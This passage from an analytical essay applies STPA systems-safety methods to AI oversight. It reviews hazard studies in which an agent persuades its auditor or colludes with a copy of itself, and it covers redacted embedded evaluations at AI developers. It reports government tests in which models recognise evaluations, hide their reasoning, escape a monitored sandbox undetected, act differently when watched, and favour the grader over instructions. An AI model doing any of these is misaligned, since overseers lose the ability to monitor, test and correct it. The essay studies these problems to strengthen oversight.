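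### STPA applied to AI

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined an AI company whose researchers use an agent (a model that can plan and carry out tasks) to write code and run experiments. The loss to prevent is a leak of the company's secret code. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy. A weaker model and a second copy of the agent check its work, and a human auditor inspects anything that looks suspicious.

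In one scenario the agent persuades the auditor to pass harmful code. Mylius lists several causes, including the designers' assumption that the agent would not try to influence the auditor and the lack of a second check on the auditor's decisions. He adds that an agent could build a relationship with an auditor who never rotates to other work. The Minerals Management Service had a similar problem with offshore inspectors who went hunting and fishing at the industry's expense.

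In another of Mylius's scenarios, the security team notices an attempted leak but delays shutting the agent down because research managers want important work finished and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. In Mylius's analysis, as in Spencer's analysis of Bear Stearns, which he cites, the company's self-interest affects only its own staff. His system contains no regulator, and all six losses he lists are losses to the company. This boundary is sensible for a company guarding its secrets, and he notes that a broader analysis could include regulators and national security.

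Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe an AI model that could be strategic in the full sense. It may have goals that its designers did not intend, obey commands only when they do not interfere with those goals, and have its own model of the human controller. Uesako's entries for TEPCO and Spencer's for Bear Stearns had nothing like this last item. Barrett and colleagues partly justify using STPA here by pointing to companies, since a chief executive already controls an organisation of thousands that is collectively more capable than any one person. (They also allow for benign disobedience, as when a model refuses a command that would create a hazard.)

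They leave regulators, and people who subvert controls, out of their detailed analysis. But they suggest that powerful investors may resist limits on AI, and they list this among the reasons human controllers might fail to act. This puts industry influence in the controller's entry, where Spencer and Uesako also put it.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a generic developer that uses AI agents to write its own code. They treated developers' published safety frameworks as a design and looked for gaps in it. They found four control actions that the frameworks assign to no one specific: maintaining access rules, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. The frameworks name someone who can widen a model's deployment but no one who can narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues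 caution that people inside the companies may have these duties. Their evidence is largely what developers chose to publish, so it cannot show whether a control is missing or only undisclosed.

The paper also uses FRAM, a method that looks for ways ordinary work can weaken sound controls. For example, exceptions to permissions accumulate, and agents submit more code while the number of human reviewers stays the same. This weakening is close to Rasmussen's drift. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best, and the paper acknowledges that a model that adapts strategically to avoid monitoring would violate this assumption.

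| Study | Could the AI model be strategic? | Is the developer strategic towards a regulator? |
|---|---|---|
| Mylius | Yes; it may influence its auditor | No; competitive pressure only delays a shutdown |
| Barrett and colleagues | Yes; it may have its own goals and a model of its controller | No; regulators are out of scope |
| Carlucci and colleagues | None of the FRAM scenarios requires it | No; the system ends at the developer's boundary |

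All three studies address much of their advice to the people who build or run AI systems. Those people could act on a finding about an agent, but a finding about how developers handle oversight would have to go to somebody who oversees the developers.

### The structure above an AI developer

Legislatures, at the top of the diagram, have begun to regulate AI developers. As Carlucci and colleagues describe, California's law SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for assessing catastrophic risks, and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act requires them to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. In both cases the developer writes much of what the public reads, which makes independent feedback more important.

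Some of that feedback now comes from outside evaluators working inside the companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes assessments involving METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

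In a STAMP diagram, these evaluators are sensors rather than controllers. They can examine a developer and publish what they find, but they have no authority to make it stop or change anything. Their findings affect safety only if they reach somebody who can act on them, such as a manager, a legislator or a court. The developer can influence what reaches people outside the company.

According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require redactions of some sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most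 of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement about which to prefer.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In its October announcement, it also mentioned malicious actors who could misuse safety information. Both are good reasons to keep some evidence private, and the alternative to redacting may be to show evaluators less.

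METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its readers therefore at least know that something is missing, which is an improvement on Walkerton, where health officials did not know there was a bad laboratory result to ask about.

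Readers cannot tell from the redactions whether a developer is acting strategically, because a company might remove a page to protect either its trade secrets or its reputation. A company concerned only with trade secrets should remove reassuring evidence as readily as alarming evidence. METR has seen what Anthropic removed and could state whether the missing evidence would make a reader more or less worried overall, without revealing much about the technology.

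Developers do let evaluators disagree with them in public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report and promised another review if the changes affected its opinion. Some assessments also keep their main evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

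OpenAI's terms are similar in part. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

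The rule about employees matters because insiders supplied some of the best evidence in the company cases. A tip, for example, revealed Chubu Electric's falsified seismic data. OpenAI may have a good reason for the rule, since an employee speaking informally can be wrong or unaware of the wider context. But an attestation turns an employee's account into a company statement, and a regulator would already have ways to get company statements.

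| Arrangement | What the developer can hold back | What the evaluator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Non-public information, in METR's October assessment | Disclose that redactions occurred and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential evidence; employees' statements that OpenAI does not attest to | Explain how this limits its conclusions |
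| OpenAI's principles for outside assessors | Findings, until it has had time to fix them | Publish afterwards |

### Helping to design the controller

The last row of the table comes from a document that OpenAI published before it signed its agreements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the document contains four areas and seven principles that the company wants outside assessors to follow. Requests for time to fix a problem before publication are common in computer security, where announcing a weakness too early can help attackers. Such a request is less obviously suitable when the finding is that a company's safety argument is weak, because an attacker could do little with that.

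OpenAI also helped decide what each assessor would examine. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. It will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that departs from what the developers intended, and it sets its own priorities within that run. The choice of run matters for the same reason that Chubu's choice of seismic waves did, but somebody with access to OpenAI's records could check whether the run is the largest.

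The first assessments are short. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, but it lasts only six weeks, and drift would be hard to see in that time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, had recommended continuous assessments, detailed reports at least quarterly, and a clear way for evaluators to escalate concerns.

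OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Safety researchers complained that OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of this, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but he praises the choice of assessors, thinks the programme plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

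That is perhaps the main weakness of the arrangement. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back is in much the same position as the SEC officials who said that the investment banks could leave their programme. Anthropic tries to reduce the problem by requiring evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally, but they may still need the company to give them access to do their work.

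Under these terms, a company helps design the feedback by which others judge it. An analyst would look for this when drawing the company as a controller of its regulator. The terms don't amount to evasion or capture, because the developers invited the evaluators in and the evaluators can describe the limits on what they publish.

To respect developers' reasons for secrecy, Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers publish aggregated or redacted figures, such as how long they take to respond to a monitor's alarm, and give the full data in confidence to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. Evaluators could also send the auditor their unredacted reports. The auditor would need enough staff to understand them, or it would be overloaded like the drilling engineer in New Orleans who handled several hundred permit applications a year.

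### When a model suspects a test

One level down in the diagram, the developer is the controller and the AI model is the controlled process. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests advanced models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected when it warned of the problem in May.

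In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. This makes good results harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that the model would have acted differently if it hadn't considered that possibility.

How much harder depends on a second figure, the share of ordinary tasks in which the model has the same suspicion. Suppose that 1 session in 100 is a test and that the model suspects a test in 96 per cent of tests and 2 per cent of ordinary sessions. (Only the 96 per cent is a real measurement.) The share of suspected tests that really are tests is then

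(0.96 × 0.01) / (0.96 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.33

which is far above the 1 per cent that guessing would give. If the model also suspects a test in 90 per cent of ordinary sessions, the share falls to about 1 per cent, and its suspicion says almost nothing about where it is. A model like that might behave unusually well in tests, but it would behave equally well in most of its ordinary work. Volkswagen's engine software was dangerous because it was seldom wrong in either direction. Evaluators therefore need both rates, and a high rate of suspicion in tests is only half of the evidence.

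The most direct evidence is that models sometimes performed differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI results. Apollo Research also reports that its work with OpenAI has shown models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affecting their behaviour. Under the definition used for firms, conduct is strategic if it depends on a prediction about the observer. But a model could also have learned to associate certain settings with certain behaviour without predicting anything. Volkswagen's software likewise made no prediction when it matched a stored profile.

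AISI's other results concern what models can do when researchers ask them to, and say less about what they would choose to do. 凤凰网科技 gives these figures:

- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes.
- Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
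- Researchers told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.

The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, so it corresponds to about 16 per cent of all runs. The researchers tested a version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. These results are strong evidence that monitoring is getting harder, but weak evidence about motive, because the models were following instructions.

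Apollo Research also describes a result that bears on motive. As reinforcement learning progressed, models increasingly favoured what the grader of their work seemed to prefer over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. Walkerton's operators knowingly wrote down 0.5 because the ministry wanted that figure, whereas training can produce a similar pattern just by rewarding whatever the grader prefers.

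### Where the comparison between firms and models fails

A model and a firm can both respond to oversight, but an analyst would have to study them differently.

| | Company | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Usually known in outline: profit, costs, penalties | Developers know what training rewarded, but not exactly what goals resulted |
| Legal liability | Fines, damages, prosecution of managers | None of its own; it falls on people and companies |
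| Insiders | Employees, e-mails, whistleblowers | No colleagues in the usual sense; written reasoning, where it exists |
| Internal states | Investigators cannot observe what managers think | Researchers can measure them, but only partly understand them |
| Retraining | A regulator cannot rewrite a company's aims | The developer can retrain the model |

A model's unknown incentives are the biggest obstacle to applying the methods from the company cases to AI models. A regulator can estimate whether a fine will deter evasion because it can assume that a company would rather pay less. Nobody can make an equally safe assumption about a model. Barrett and colleagues describe two ways a model could end up with the wrong goals. Its developers may have rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted, or training may have produced a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards.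 In either case, the model could pass its tests and then behave differently in new conditions.

A model also has no money or licence to lose. Penalties can change its behaviour only by giving its developer a reason to change it, so the developer's incentives matter even to someone who worries only about models. Investigators must then be able to reconstruct what the model did. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability do not justify this.

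The company cases relied heavily on whistleblowers and on internal messages, such as Merck's e-mails, that were not written for investigators. A model's written reasoning can provide similar evidence, but AISI's results suggest that it will reveal less as models become able to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Another copy of the model is a doubtful substitute for a whistleblower, and Mylius considers the possibility that the two might collude.

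AI researchers have a large advantage over accident investigators because they can run a model again. Nobody could rerun TEPCO's decisions with a stricter regulator, but a developer can give the same model the same task a thousand times, with and without signs of monitoring, and compare the results. The comparison gives a clear answer only if the model finds no signs of monitoring in the unmonitored version. Otherwise, the model may tailor the feedback it gives the developer in both versions. Developers can also examine a model's internal workings, as Goodfire's staff will do at OpenAI, which might show that the model treats a task as monitored even when its output never mentions monitoring.

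Developers can retrain a model, a power that no regulator has over a company's managers, but retraining depends on the same measurements. If a test cannot distinguish a model that behaves well from one that behaves well only during tests, training on the test will reward both. Retraining can also disrupt the controls around the model. A company seldom replaces all its managers at once, but a developer can replace a whole model, and Carlucci and colleagues point out that monitors set up for the old one may then suddenly no longer fit.

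Barrett and colleagues warn that AI systems may also differ from people in speed and in the scale of possible deception. A plant manager can mislead one inspector at a time, while a developer may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same flaw. But each copy also gives a monitor another chance to catch that flaw.

An AI developer could report its test results in good faith and still mislead a regulator, if its model behaved differently during the tests. The company cases do not prepare an analyst for this interaction between the two levels. At Volkswagen, somebody knew that the test results were misleading. A duty of candour would not reveal the AI developer's error, so an evaluator would need to test the model itself, under conditions the developer did not choose, as well as check that the developer had reported its own tests accurately.
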